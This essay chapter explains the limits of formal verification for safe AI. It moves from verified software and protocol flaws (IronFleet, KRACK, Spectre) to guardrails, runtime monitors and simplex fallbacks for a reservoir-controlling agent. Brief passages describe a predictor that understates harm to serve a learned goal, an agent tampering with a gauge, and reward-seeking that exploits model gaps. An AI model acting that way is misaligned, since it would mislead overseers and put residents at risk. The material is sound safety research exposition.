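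IronFleet had the fewest unproved components and no shim-layer bugs. Its problems were in the specification and the tools. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch off its protection against repeated requests, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers knew about the gap but did not consider it a bug, because they understood the guarantee differently. A programmer using IronFleet to count payments might have understood it as Fonseca and colleagues did.

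In the worst tool failure, incompatible libraries in IronFleet's package crashed the prover. The build tool found the line reporting zero errors and stopped reading before the message about the crash, so it passed every program, including ones that asserted something false. Both mistakes were outside the part of the verifier that reasons about proofs.

None of the 16 bugs was in a protocol, although Fonseca and colleagues searched specifically for protocol bugs. They also sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used, unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs, at least one in each system. The comparison is rough, since those systems were larger and had far more users to find their bugs. But the difference fits how verification works, because a verified component can violate its specification only if the programmer makes a mistake and a fault in the verification tools hides it.

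Most of these errors were structural, because the model left out repeated messages and half-finished writes entirely. One was more like a slightly wrong inflow figure. Verdi had reserved too little memory for incoming messages, and the developers fixed it by raising a number.

The components at fault typically had only a few hundred lines of code, which made them practical to test. The study's toolkit detects 13 of the 16 bugs. Some of its checks are very simple, such as confirming that the verifier rejects a false statement. The study covered only three systems, and Fonseca and colleagues concentrated on source code and specifications, so they may have missed bugs in other things the proofs relied on.

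### A secret key installed twice

The Wi-Fi flaw that Mathy Vanhoef found in 2017 affected far more people. When a phone joins a network protected by the WPA2 standard, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh encryption key. Vanhoef (2017), in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, notes that nobody had found an attack on this handshake in over a decade, apart from guessing the password. Researchers had proved that the key stays secret and that the encryption protocol is secure.

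The phone encrypts each packet of data by combining it with a stream of random-looking digits, which it computes from the key and the packet's number. It must never use the same stream twice. Suppose encryption adds a secret digit to each digit of the message. If it adds the same secret digit to a 2 and a 5, the results differ by 3 whatever the secret is, so anyone who sees both results and knows the first digit was 2 can work out the second.

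After the third message of the handshake, the phone installs the key and starts numbering its packets from the beginning. If the phone's reply gets lost, the access point sends the third message again. Many devices responded to the repeated message by installing the same key again and restarting the numbering, so they reused old keystreams. An attacker within radio range could cause this by blocking the reply.

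Both proofs remained valid. The attacker never learned the key, and the encryption was secure as long as packet numbers did not repeat. But neither proof covered the flaw. The model of the handshake had no step in which the phone installs the key, so nobody could use it to check how often that happens, and the model of the encryption assumed that packet numbers would not repeat.

*A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* later closed this gap with the first model detailed enough to show the attacks. The model reproduces the attacks without the patches that followed Vanhoef's discovery, and with suitable patches the keys are provably secure. The work took about 12 person-months, much of it spent understanding a standard of more than 3,000 pages. By then the modellers knew that key installation mattered, while the people who wrote the earlier proofs had the same standard but no known attack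 to guide them.

### Processors that leak through timing

In January 2018, researchers published two attacks, Spectre and Meltdown, that exploit the way modern processors save time. A program often has to check something before it reads from memory, such as whether it is allowed to read the requested item. If the answer is slow to arrive, the processor guesses it and carries on, which is called speculative execution. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results.

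The discarded work leaves a trace in the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. In a Spectre attack, the attacker makes the processor predict wrongly and read a secret value, say 83, then fetch entry 83 of a table that the attacker can also use. The processor discards both results, but entry 83 stays in the cache. The attacker then times how long each entry takes to load and learns that the secret is 83 because entry 83 loads fastest.

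The usual formal model of a processor describes the result of each instruction but leaves out the cache and how long the instruction takes. In that model, work the processor discards has no effect. Someone could therefore correctly prove that one program can't read another's data, and the data would still leak on a real chip. Browser developers had relied on similar informal arguments to keep code from different websites apart.

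Cryptographers had been stealing keys through timing since the 1990s, so the missing variable was well known. But time is difficult to add to the model, because processor manuals specify what an instruction does and rarely how long it takes, which depends on chip details that manufacturers mostly don't publish. Even when people have designed the whole environment, its published description can omit what an attacker needs.

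### Proofs that held up under attack

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the innermost part of an operating system and controls which programs can use which memory and devices. In 2009, seL4's developers proved that its roughly 8,700 lines of C match their specification, after about 20 person-years of work on the proof and its tools. They later proved that the kernel can stop programs from altering or reading each other's data.

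The US defence research agency DARPA tested what such proofs are worth in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which began in 2012. At the start, a team of professional attackers could take over the programme's small quadcopter. Engineers then rebuilt the software of several vehicles, including Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. They used seL4 to separate the critical parts of the software from the rest and concentrated on those parts instead of proving all of it. The attackers had six weeks with Little Bird and started with control of the part of the computer that ran its camera, but they could not get from there to the flight controls.

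The Little Bird test is better evidence than another proof would have been, because attackers do not have to respect the model's assumptions. But a test team can try only the attacks it knows or can invent in the time available, and this test took place before Spectre was public. The proofs also supported a fairly narrow claim, that one part of the computer cannot interfere with another, and did not cover whether the helicopter would stay in the air in a strong gust.

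The seL4 developers publish the assumptions behind their proofs. The hardware must match its description. Some low-level code, including the code that starts the kernel, must be correct even though it has not been verified. Devices that can write directly to memory must be either trustworthy or restricted. The developers say their confidentiality proof does not cover what a program can learn from timing.

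The list excluded timing attacks years before Spectre and Meltdown. Listing them didn't protect anybody, and the developers had to change the x86 version of seL4 in response to Meltdown. But anyone who had read the list knew that the proof didn't cover these attacks and could look for protection elsewhere. A list like this works best for known omissions. The Wi-Fi proofs would have needed an entry for key installation, which nobody had thought of.

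### Claude's proofs for 123 libraries

The proofs that Anthropic reported in October 2026 took only a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They covered 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse.

The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to look for crashes. Claude's task was to go beyond the inputs already tested and prove that no input smaller than 64 MB causes a crash. The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a test calls into a library, and show that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed check. A small proof-checking program then confirmed each proof.

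OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines. While constructing them, Claude found and repaired hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, including a memory overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured text files. These repairs are a large benefit even if the environment model is imperfect, because a real bug is worth fixing however it was found.

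The guarantee is narrower than a phrase like "123 verified libraries" suggests. According to EconoTimes, it applies to a program that runs on its own in a single thread, with a fixed amount of memory, on a modelled version of Linux and a RISC-V processor. OpenNET adds that the proofs do not cover problems caused by several threads running at once, code loaded at runtime, or faulty hardware. Most phones and servers use other processor designs, so the compiled code they run is not the code that was verified. The proofs also do not show that the libraries are free of other bugs. A library that decodes a picture wrongly and then exits normally would usually still satisfy the specification.

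Another part of the project shows how to test a model instead of assuming it is correct. Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the programming language Python, with a proof that it follows a formal description of how CPython, the standard interpreter, behaves. The project ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs through both interpreters. They agreed on 99.95%, and the differences were known special cases. Engineers would call this validation, and no dam or aircraft project could run so many tests. But the 99.95% is an average over random programs, so it doesn't measure how often the interpreters would agree on programs an attacker chose.

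*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system at Google DeepMind that proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal, from the protocol down to the machine code. Connecting the two levels addresses the kind of gap that Vanhoef exploited. The proof has about 6.5 million lines that a computer can check, but it rests on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that people have to trust. An omission would be hard to notice in a document that long.

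### A wider boundary

Proof removes faults from the part it covers, so a growing share of the remaining faults lies at the boundary with the environment. This is mostly good for software, because the boundary is often small and engineers know where it is. They can also test it quickly, since a tool can duplicate a message a thousand times in a minute.

An agent that runs a reservoir has the same software boundary and a much larger physical one. Chapar's developers could have learned from network documentation that messages may be repeated, but no document lists everything that a river, a rusty gate or the operators of an upstream dam may do. Attackers found the Wi-Fi and processor flaws by looking for behaviour that the models left out, and an agent's search for reward, as described earlier, can also find such behaviour.

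The reservoir's engineers could reuse some of these methods. They could follow HACMS and let the agent control the gates only through a small, formally verified program that enforces fixed limits. They could also follow Fonseca and colleagues' tool and test the controller with gauge readings that freeze, arrive late or are half a metre too low. At Taum Sauk, such a test might have shown that the pumps would keep running after the reservoir was full.

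Engineers can run such tests overnight on a copy of the software, but they can't copy the valley and its residents. To find out how residents respond to a false flood warning, engineers would have to issue one, and the residents might then take the next warning less seriously.

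## Proving safety against many models at once

Engineers can account for model error by proving that the agent is safe in every model in a set, rather than proving it for a single best guess and adding an error bound afterwards. The guarantee then holds if the real environment matches any model in the set, however hard the agent searched for a favourable plan. It is hard to find a set large enough to include a matching model but small enough for the proof to succeed.

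### Limits without probabilities

The simplest way to get such a set is to over-approximate, using a model that allows every behaviour the real system can show, and usually more. Suppose the reservoir has room for another 36 million cubic metres, the river never brings in more than 3,000 cubic metres per second, and the gates always release at least 1,000. The reservoir then gains at most 2,000 cubic metres per second, or 7.2 million per hour, so it cannot overflow in less than five hours.

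That short proof covers every pattern of inflow the model allows, because the model limits the inflow without assigning probabilities. Computer scientists call this nondeterminism. The model specifies what may happen, and the proof must hold in the worst case. Engineers still have to justify the figure of 3,000, but not a probability for each kind of storm.

The drawback is that the same model supports no claim about the sixth hour, even if the river has never stayed at its maximum for that long. The modelling language ARIA is funding would combine the two approaches.

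### Intervals instead of single probabilities

An interval Markov decision process gives each transition probability a lower and an upper limit instead of a single value. Letting the chance of each die face vary by up to 1/36 turned the orchard game into such a process. The verifier assumes that an adversary, which *Robust Markov Decision Processes* calls "nature", always picks the most harmful probabilities within the limits.

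Suppose the lake is so full that any surge from the upstream dam would make it overflow, and the agent needs a day to lower the water. If the chance of a surge is 0.001 in each hour, the chance of at least one in 24 hours is 1 − 0.999^24, or about 2.4%. If the engineers know only that the hourly chance is between 0.001 and 0.003, the worst case is 0.003 in every hour, which gives 1 − 0.997^24, or about 7.0%. An owner who tolerates a 5% risk would therefore approve the agent if the analysis used the single figure, but reject it if the analysis used the interval.

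When there are more than two possible next states, nature first gives each one its minimum probability. It then adds as much as possible to the most dangerous state, then to the next most dangerous, until the total is 1.

| Lake level in the next hour | Interval | Chance of overtopping afterwards | Nature's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | 0.4 to 0.6 | 1% | 0.4 |
| Stays the same | 0.2 to 0.4 | 2% | 0.3 |
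| Rises | 0.1 to 0.3 | 10% | 0.3 |

The worst case here is 4.0%, compared with 3.1% at the middle of each interval. The verifier finds the worst case for every state, working backwards through the hours as before.

The method takes the worst probabilities separately in every state, which can be far too pessimistic when the unknown probabilities are linked. Suppose the hourly chances of a surge by day and by night each lie between 0.001 and 0.003, and are known to add up to 0.004. Treating the intervals separately again gives a worst case of 7.0%. But a higher chance by day means a lower one by night, so with 12 hours of each, the real figure is about 4.7% however the 0.004 is split between them.

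*Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) preserves such links by writing the transition probabilities as formulas that share unknown quantities. In its example, a controller communicates with a Mars rover through two unreliable satellite channels. The chance that a message arrives is a mixture of the two channels' unknown reliabilities, in known proportions that depend on the rover's position. Measurements at one position rule out some combinations of reliabilities, which can narrow the range of possible arrival probabilities at positions the rover has never visited. Finding the best policy for a model with such links is very hard in general, so the paper encloses the exact set of possible transition probabilities in a simpler, slightly larger one. The guarantee still holds after this step, provided the formulas are right.

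### How data set the width

Engineers usually calculate the intervals from counts. Suppose they recorded 16 surges in a year (8,760 hours). The Clopper–Pearson method, a standard method, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.001 to 0.003 for the hourly probability of a surge. The table shows how the interval changes with more data or a stricter confidence requirement.

| Records | Confidence requirement | Interval for the hourly chance | Worst case over a day |
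|---|---|---|---|
| 16 surges in 1 year | 95% for this probability alone | 0.0010 to 0.0030 | 7% |
| 160 surges in 10 years | 95% for this probability alone | 0.0016 to 0.0021 | 5% |
| 16 surges in 1 year | 95% for a million probabilities together | 0.0003 to 0.0057 | 13% |

The third row matters because all the intervals in a proof have to be right at once. Schnitzer and colleagues divide the permitted chance of error equally among the transition probabilities, just as the bounds on many plans divide it among the plans. With a million transition probabilities, each interval is allowed only a one in 20 million chance of being wrong. That makes the surge interval almost three times as wide, which is a modest increase for a million simultaneous claims.

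Missing data cause a much bigger problem. If nobody has ever tried an action in some state, the probability interval for each possible next state runs from 0 to 1. The reservoir's records cover only a tiny fraction of the model's states and actions. In a model learned from counts alone, the lake could therefore go over the crest after almost any action not covered by the records, and the verifier could prove almost nothing.

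This caution is sometimes right. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a delivery robot that has trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor and finds a shortcut. The robot's model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but it is used by forklifts, which the robot has never encountered. Delgrange wants the verifier to mark such routes as uncertified. Intervals of 0 to 1 would do that automatically, provided the model includes collision as a possible outcome there.

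To prove anything useful, engineers have to add knowledge that is not in the counts. They can assume that a surge is equally likely at every lake level and pool the records, or rule out physically impossible next states, such as a ten-metre rise in an hour. Many learning methods also assume that the list of possible next states is known in advance. The model may then exclude an event because nobody thought of it, and no amount of data would add it.

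The counts also have to come from independent observations. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) treats each recorded step as independent, which is justified if the model's state contains everything relevant. But if each release from the upstream dam lasts four hours, the 16 surge hours come from only four independent events. The interval for the share of hours with a surge should then be about 0.0005 to 0.0047, more than twice as wide as originally calculated.

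### Using past prediction errors

Conformal prediction uses past prediction errors to set a limit on the next one, without assuming anything about the shape of their distribution. Suppose a model has predicted the peak levels of 99 floods that weren't used to build it. Engineers rank the errors from smallest to largest and find that the 95th is 40 cm. The next flood's error is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so it has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than 40 cm. This works even with a poor model, although the limit will be larger.

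The only major assumption is exchangeability, which *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines as the joint distribution staying the same when the data are reordered. Independent floods from an unchanging climate would satisfy this assumption. A trend towards larger floods would violate it, since the newest flood would be more likely to have the largest error.

A safety proof usually needs a limit on the model's error that holds for a whole period. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) notes that one can divide the permitted chance of exceeding the limit among the time steps. For 95% confidence over 24 hours, each hour then needs about 99.8% confidence, which requires at least 479 recorded days. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) needs less data because it gives each recorded run a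 single score, its worst error at any time, so the number of runs needed does not grow with their length. In the simplest version of this method, 19 days would be enough for 95% confidence, but reducing the chance of exceeding the limit to one in a million would still take 999,999 days.

These limits contain most outcomes but not all. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) points out that a conformal set can be far from the full set of states the system can reach. The guarantee would still hold if the dam failed in the 5% of cases outside the limits.

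A more serious weakness for AI agents is that every policy update violates exchangeability, because the recorded errors came from the old policy, as *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) observes. The paper's remedy is to widen the old limit by a margin for how much the surroundings could change in response to the new policy, which requires a bound on that change. Another remedy gives more weight to past cases that resemble what the new policy will encounter. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) reports that this approach has been limited in practice because the weights are hard to calculate, particularly with many variables.

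### Measuring the gap to a simulator

Conformal limits apply to runs like those already recorded, while a simulation-gap function limits the model's error for each state and action, which is closer to what a proof about a planning agent needs. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) compares a simple mathematical model of a wheeled robot with a detailed simulator that includes random effects such as sensor noise.

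They first choose a grid of states and run the simulator 1,000 times for every state and action. They then fit a function that is at least as large as the difference between the model's prediction and the simulator's average, and add an allowance for states between the grid points, based on how quickly the difference can change. A control program treats the result as a disturbance that could push the robot in any direction. It searches for a policy that reaches the target without hitting an obstacle, even under the worst such disturbance.

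An earlier version of the method assumed that the simulator had no randomness, and its controller hit obstacles in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs. The new controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs. The comparison shows how a formal guarantee can fail because of one false assumption about the system it describes.

The new guarantee holds with a probability of about 96%, and only for the robot's average path. An average path can be safe when individual runs are not, for example if the robot sometimes drifts into a wall on the left and sometimes into one on the right. Sangeerth and colleagues also had to assume limits on the simulator's variability and on how quickly its behaviour changes between grid points, and they estimated both limits from data.

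Most importantly, the guarantee applies to the simulator and extends to a real robot only if the simulator is close to reality. Measuring the gap with real data is left for future work. The same is true of *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025), which represents the gap with a neural network.

Methods that do use real trials have to decide how large a gap to allow between simulation and reality. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) notes that certificates based on an assumed gap are valid only if the assumption is correct, and that a more cautious assumption makes the certificate weaker. An alternative is to run the same cases in simulation and reality and estimate the difference. This works best with the simulator whose error varies least, even if another simulator's error is smaller. For example, if a simulator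 always predicts a lake level 20 cm too high, engineers can subtract 20 cm.

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) studies agents that train in simulation and must pass a statistical safety test before deployment. As the gap between simulation and reality grows, a good simulation result guarantees a smaller safety margin in reality, and the real-world test may need more data. For self-driving cars, *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) finds that methods for using imperfect simulators work under explicit assumptions but provide no general confidence score for simulation results.

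### A cautious choice among theories

The sets so far treat every model inside them as equally possible. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) also uses the evidence for each model. Its system starts with a list of models and a prior probability for each, and updates the probabilities as data arrive. A guardrail checks each action before the agent takes it and rejects it if any plausible model predicts too high a chance of harm.

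A theory counts as plausible if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The central result is this:

> If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm never exceeds the highest chance predicted by any plausible theory.

The result covers every action and every moment, and it does not require independent data. Suppose the reservoir's guardrail is considering a gate setting and has three theories:

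| Theory | Probability after seeing the data | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| The river behaves as in past records | 90% | 0.01% |
| The upstream dam releases water in wet weeks | 9% | 2% |
| The gate motors are about to fail | 1% | 30% |

The average prediction, weighted by probability, is about 0.5%, so a guardrail that used the average would accept the action under a limit of 1%. With α = 0.05, only the first two theories are plausible. The guardrail then uses the second theory's 2% and rejects the action.

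But α = 0.05 may be too large for the theorem to apply. If the true theory's prior probability was 10% and the owner wants 95% confidence, α must be below 0.005. The third theory then counts as plausible too, and the bound rises to 30%. If the true theory's prior was one in a million, α must be below one in 20 million, and much more far-fetched theories can block an action.

A simpler result applies when the data are independent samples from a fixed distribution. The guardrail picks the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm. In the table, that is the failing-motors theory. After enough data, the chosen theory's predicted chance of harm is at least as high as the true chance. The result doesn't establish how much data is enough.

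Both results require the true theory to have a prior probability above zero. If no theory on the list includes the upstream dam, updating cannot add one that does. With independent data, the probabilities then concentrate on whichever theories fit best, and those may fit thousands of ordinary days well while badly underestimating the risk on a night when the dam releases water. Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem how to avoid needing a complete and correct theory.

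They also consider a theory that is wrong only about how people record harm. "The lake has overtopped" and "the gauge reports that the lake has overtopped" make identical predictions while the gauge works, so no data from that period can tell them apart. With a small enough α, the guardrail keeps both theories. If the first theory counts tampering with the gauge as harmful, the agent can avoid tampering before it has happened.

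#### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a small game in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of ten levers. Each lever has ten features that are either present or absent, and a hidden rule determines which features raise the reward. There are 1,024 possible rules, all equally likely at the start. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the game ends, so the levers with the best rewards are also the most dangerous. A game lasts at most 25 turns, and the researchers ran 10,000 games for each setting.

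When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When α was close to 1, it rejected few actions, and the agent earned more up to a point. But at the loosest harm limit, the agent often died too early to benefit. With α in between, the guardrail performed about as well as one that used the average prediction, and sometimes led to both more deaths and less reward.

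Even in this simple game, the theorem gives no assurance unless α is below about 0.001, because the true rule has a prior probability of 1 in 1,024. At larger values of α, the guardrail still overestimated harm more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly for the safer levers. It usually underestimated the danger of actions with a true 50% chance of an explosion.

Even a guardrail that used the true rule often let the agent die when it allowed a 10% risk of death per turn, since that risk compounds to a 93% chance of death over 25 turns.

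### Whether the predictor itself can be trusted

In practice, a neural network would have to estimate the probabilities of the theories, and it might underestimate harm in a way that serves some goal it picked up in training. To address this risk, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a predictor on statements that distinguish observed facts from claims somebody made, and never rewarding it for what happens after people use its predictions. A guardrail would withhold any answer that the predictor estimates would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount.

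They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind this guardrail would still raise the odds of the harm beyond an acceptable level. Their theorem is

> chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous, before training, within any narrow range of scores on the training objective. C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that the trained predictor is dangerous would be at most one in a million.

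The proof takes a few lines once C and R exist, so the safety case depends on whether they are small. The paper argues that they are but does not prove it, and says that nobody can compute either directly in practice. It argues that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. For instance, for a chatbot to gradually harm 100 users, the guardrail might have to misjudge 100 messages to each of them. If 1% of predictors made each error and the errors were independent, only one predictor in 10^20,000 would make all 10,000 errors.

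The paper presents that figure as an illustration, and its theorem does not assume independence. Independence would be a poor assumption, because a single blind spot, such as failing to recognise emotional dependence, could cause all 10,000 errors. The argument for a small C is more convincing. Training that never rewards a predictor for its effects on the world gives no direct advantage to one that manipulates people.

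The theorem also measures danger by the ideal Bayesian probabilities given the available data, rather than by the truth. It separately assumes that the guardrail would be adequate if the predictor matched those probabilities perfectly. So it addresses whether the predictor understates a risk that the evidence supports. If the training data contained nothing about the upstream dam, even a predictor that matched those probabilities perfectly could rate a dangerous gate setting as safe.

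### Screening DNA by cell entry

Critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that a set of models can be both sound, meaning that it contains the truth, and small enough to be useful for anything complicated. For example, Ammann's test of whether a virus can enter human cells is an over-approximation because it does not predict whether the virus would cause illness. The test also blocks some helpful gene therapies, because they have to enter cells too.

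Ammann suggests a second stage to reduce these false alarms. Scientists would tag every DNA fragment that might help a virus enter cells, then look for an antibody that neutralises the resulting protein. Synthesis machines would refuse a fragment only if scientists could not find such an antibody. Clinics could make the antibodies when needed, and a monitoring network would look for the tagged fragments in the environment.

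This would allow more useful DNA, but whereas the first stage rests on a claim about proteins and cell membranes, the second depends on detecting an outbreak early, producing enough antibodies and getting them to patients in time. The environment model would therefore have to include laboratories, clinics and supply chains, which are harder to bound than a patch of cell membrane.

Hatfield-Dodds was objecting to the broader idea of proving DNA safe for humans. One of his examples was the recent discovery that the human gut contains RNA that assembles itself into rectangles and serves a purpose nobody understands well. Ammann's narrower test partly avoids this objection, because a cautious model doesn't need to know what every molecule does. But the test assumes that biologists know every way into a cell, and discoveries like the gut RNA give some reason to doubt that they do.

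His point about quantum chemistry affects the test's usefulness more than its soundness. If nobody can calculate whether two proteins interact, the test can assume that they do, but each such assumption blocks more harmless DNA. At the extreme, a machine could be restricted to sequences that a safety board had already approved. This would not require modeling biology, but researchers would have to wait for the board's approval to order anything new.

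Hatfield-Dodds seems right about proving that a sequence is safe in general. Ammann's test could still be worth having, but nobody has shown how much useful DNA it would block. People would learn more from a trial on a few thousand known viruses and therapies than from further argument about whether sound models of biology are possible.

### People in the model

Human behaviour is harder to bound than chemistry, though how much harder depends on the kind of harm. For physical harm, engineers can often use limits that don't depend on psychology. A flood model can assume that residents may be anywhere in the valley, and a car's model can assume that a pedestrian may move in any direction up to some maximum speed. But a car that had to be safe whatever other drivers did could never overtake, because an oncoming driver might swerve. Engineers therefore have to exclude some physically possible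 behaviour, and the guarantee then depends on people not doing it.

People also respond to the agent. Binny (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, studies a controller that becomes more careful when it is unsure what the agents around it will do. The others react to its caution, so the recorded prediction errors become outdated. Binny's method collects new errors after each change and adjusts the controller again. In simulations with two or three agents, it avoided collisions and raised success rates by up to 9.6% over comparable methods. The proof that this process converges still relies on an assumed model of how strongly the others react.

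When an agent talks to people, their reactions have no useful limit comparable to a maximum running speed. If the model allows every possible reaction, almost any message could lead to a harmful one, so the verifier must reject almost every message. Narrowing the set of reactions would require a theory of what people can be persuaded to do. Ammann is more hopeful about systems such as electricity grids, where the behaviour of many people averages out. That is reasonable as long as people act independently, but if the agent sends the same price signal to a million households, they may all switch on their heating at once.

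### How wide the set should be

Widening a set of models makes it more likely to contain the true one, but the verifier can then prove less. One way to handle this is to start from the risk limit and work out which models satisfy it. With a 5% limit on the risk over a day, the proof for the full lake succeeds as long as the hourly chance of a surge is at most 0.0021. The engineers can report that figure with the certificate, and the owner can ask the upstream operators whether it is realistic, which is more useful than asking whether the model is accurate.

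Structural error does not fit into this trade-off. If the model has no variable for the upstream gates, the interval of 0.0016 to 0.0021 from ten years of records describes only the average hour, not a night when those gates are open. To cover that night, the interval would have to reach almost to 1, and then the verifier could not certify any policy that let the lake get this full. No interval is wide enough if the missing variable leads to a kind of harm that the model has no state for, such as polluted water from a mine upstream.

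## Checking the model while the agent is running

A runtime monitor is a program that compares the model's predictions with what happens while the system operates, and hands control to a simpler fallback controller when it finds a mismatch. It can catch an effect whose cause nobody has thought of, if the mismatch appears early enough to act on. For example, if the model leaves out surges from an upstream dam, the monitor can still detect one when the gauge shows the lake rising and the model predicted it would fall.

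### Deriving the check from the proof

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) describes how to derive the monitor from the verified model. Its example is a water tank that must never overflow. A controller sets the net flow, up to 1 litre per second in either direction. If a 10-litre tank contains 9 litres and the controller runs at least every two seconds, it may set a net inflow of at most half a litre per second, because a faster flow could overfill the tank before the controller runs again.

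A theorem prover turns the model into conditions on two successive readings:

- The flow is no more than the free space at the earlier reading divided by the longest time between runs.
- The later level equals the earlier level plus flow × elapsed time.
- The elapsed time is within its limit, and the level is never below zero.

If the controller chose 0.2 litres per second and the gauge shows 9.7 litres two seconds later instead of 9.4, the second condition fails, whatever the cause. The prover does the slow reasoning in advance, so the monitor only puts numbers into a formula. For four systems, including a car's cruise control and a ground robot, deriving the check on the controller took 0.3 to 23 seconds.

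ModelPlex uses three checks instead of monitoring the safety condition directly, which would be simpler but would raise an alarm only once the tank had overflowed. The model monitor compares the last two readings, as above. The controller monitor examines each command before it reaches the valves and replaces any that the verified model doesn't allow. The prediction monitor calculates whether a command would stay safe until the next check even if the physics deviated from the model by up to a stated amount.

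For the model monitor, Mitsch and Platzer prove the following:

If the model is provably safe, the system started in a permitted state, and every pair of successive readings has passed the check, then the current state is safe.

The basic version also requires that everything the model treats as constant has stayed constant. The result now assumes only that the model agrees with what has happened so far and that the readings are correct, not that the model is right about everything that could happen.

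The theorem covers only the moment of the check. To extend the guarantee until the next check, engineers need the prediction monitor and a limit on how far the physical system can deviate from the model. Without that limit, the fallback is not guaranteed to keep the system safe. The limit is an assumption about the real system, but it only has to hold over one control cycle at a time.

In a simulation, the tank's controller ran every two seconds, and an unexpected extra inflow began at 12 seconds. The model monitor detected it at 14 seconds, one full cycle later. Draining the tank then kept it from overflowing, but only because the extra inflow was small.

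### Staying where the fallback can recover

The simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, pairs an unverified advanced controller with a simple, verified fallback controller. A decision module chooses between them. The module has to establish that the fallback could still recover after the advanced controller's next action. Checking only that the next state is safe would not be enough, because a car heading for a wall at full speed has not yet crashed when it is a metre away, but it can no longer stop in time. As *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) points out, ModelPlex monitors work like simplex monitors but also check that the system complies with the whole model.

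This greatly reduces what engineers have to prove about the agent. At the reservoir, the module would have to show each hour only that the fallback could still keep the lake below the crest after one more hour at the agent's chosen gate setting. Nobody would need to predict the agent's behaviour over 8,760 hours. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* uses this design to answer the criticism that proofs will be feasible only over short periods. The fallback's plan still has to work for as long as the danger lasts.

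Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove the need to verify the fallback in advance. At each step:

1. The advanced controller proposes one command.
2. The fallback controller proposes a sequence of commands that begins with it and should end in lasting safety.
3. The decision module runs the sequence in its model and accepts it only if the system stays safe permanently, under every disturbance the model allows.
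4. If the module rejects the sequence or runs out of time, the system continues with the last sequence it accepted.

The system provably stays safe whatever either controller does, as long as it starts with a safe sequence and the module accepts only sequences that really are safe. The proof therefore depends on the module's model rather than the controllers.

The design suits systems that can stop safely, such as a car that can pull over or a drone that can land. A dam has no equivalent, because the lake keeps filling if the gates are shut, and opening them fully may flood a town downstream.

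Ammann also quotes a proposal, from the original paper on guaranteed safe AI, to deploy a system for a limited time. The system then shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless the verifier has approved it again. A shorter period makes each proof easier but leaves less time to produce the next one.

As with daily certificates, short periods lower the yearly risk only if somebody corrects the model between proofs. They also make the agent stop by default when nobody can renew its certificate. At the reservoir, a certificate could expire in the middle of a flood, when changing controllers is most dangerous, so the owner would want the next certificate well before the current one expires.

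### Six hours' warning, or three

A monitor protects the dam only if

> time to detect the mismatch + time to act < time until harm.

Suppose the upstream dam releases water that raises the lake by 15 cm per hour, but the model predicts no change. The lake starts 90 cm below the crest, so it would overtop the dam after six hours. The monitor needs four hours to tell the surge from ordinary error, and the gates need one more hour to open far enough to stop the rise. The lake stops rising after five hours, 15 cm below the crest.

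If the same surge arrives when the lake is only 45 cm below the crest, water goes over the dam after three hours, an hour before the alarm. The engineers would have to detect the surge sooner or keep the lake lower, since faster gates would not help. To allow for five hours of rising water, the specification would have to require a level more than 75 cm below the crest, so each hour of delay in detection takes away 15 cm of storage.

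### False alarms and delay

A monitor that reacts faster raises more false alarms. Mitsch and Platzer note that a monitor based on an exact model would probably switch to the fallback rather often, because real sensors and valves are never exact. They address this by adding the expected errors to the model before proving safety. The controller must then keep to tighter limits. If the tank's gauge can be wrong by 0.1 litres, the largest permitted inflow in the example falls from 0.5 to 0.45 litres per second.

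The reservoir's model is harder to check than the tank's because it is probabilistic. Under the tank's model, a reading is either possible or impossible. The reservoir's inflow model gives almost every rise some probability, so a monitor can only judge that a rise is too unlikely to be due to chance.

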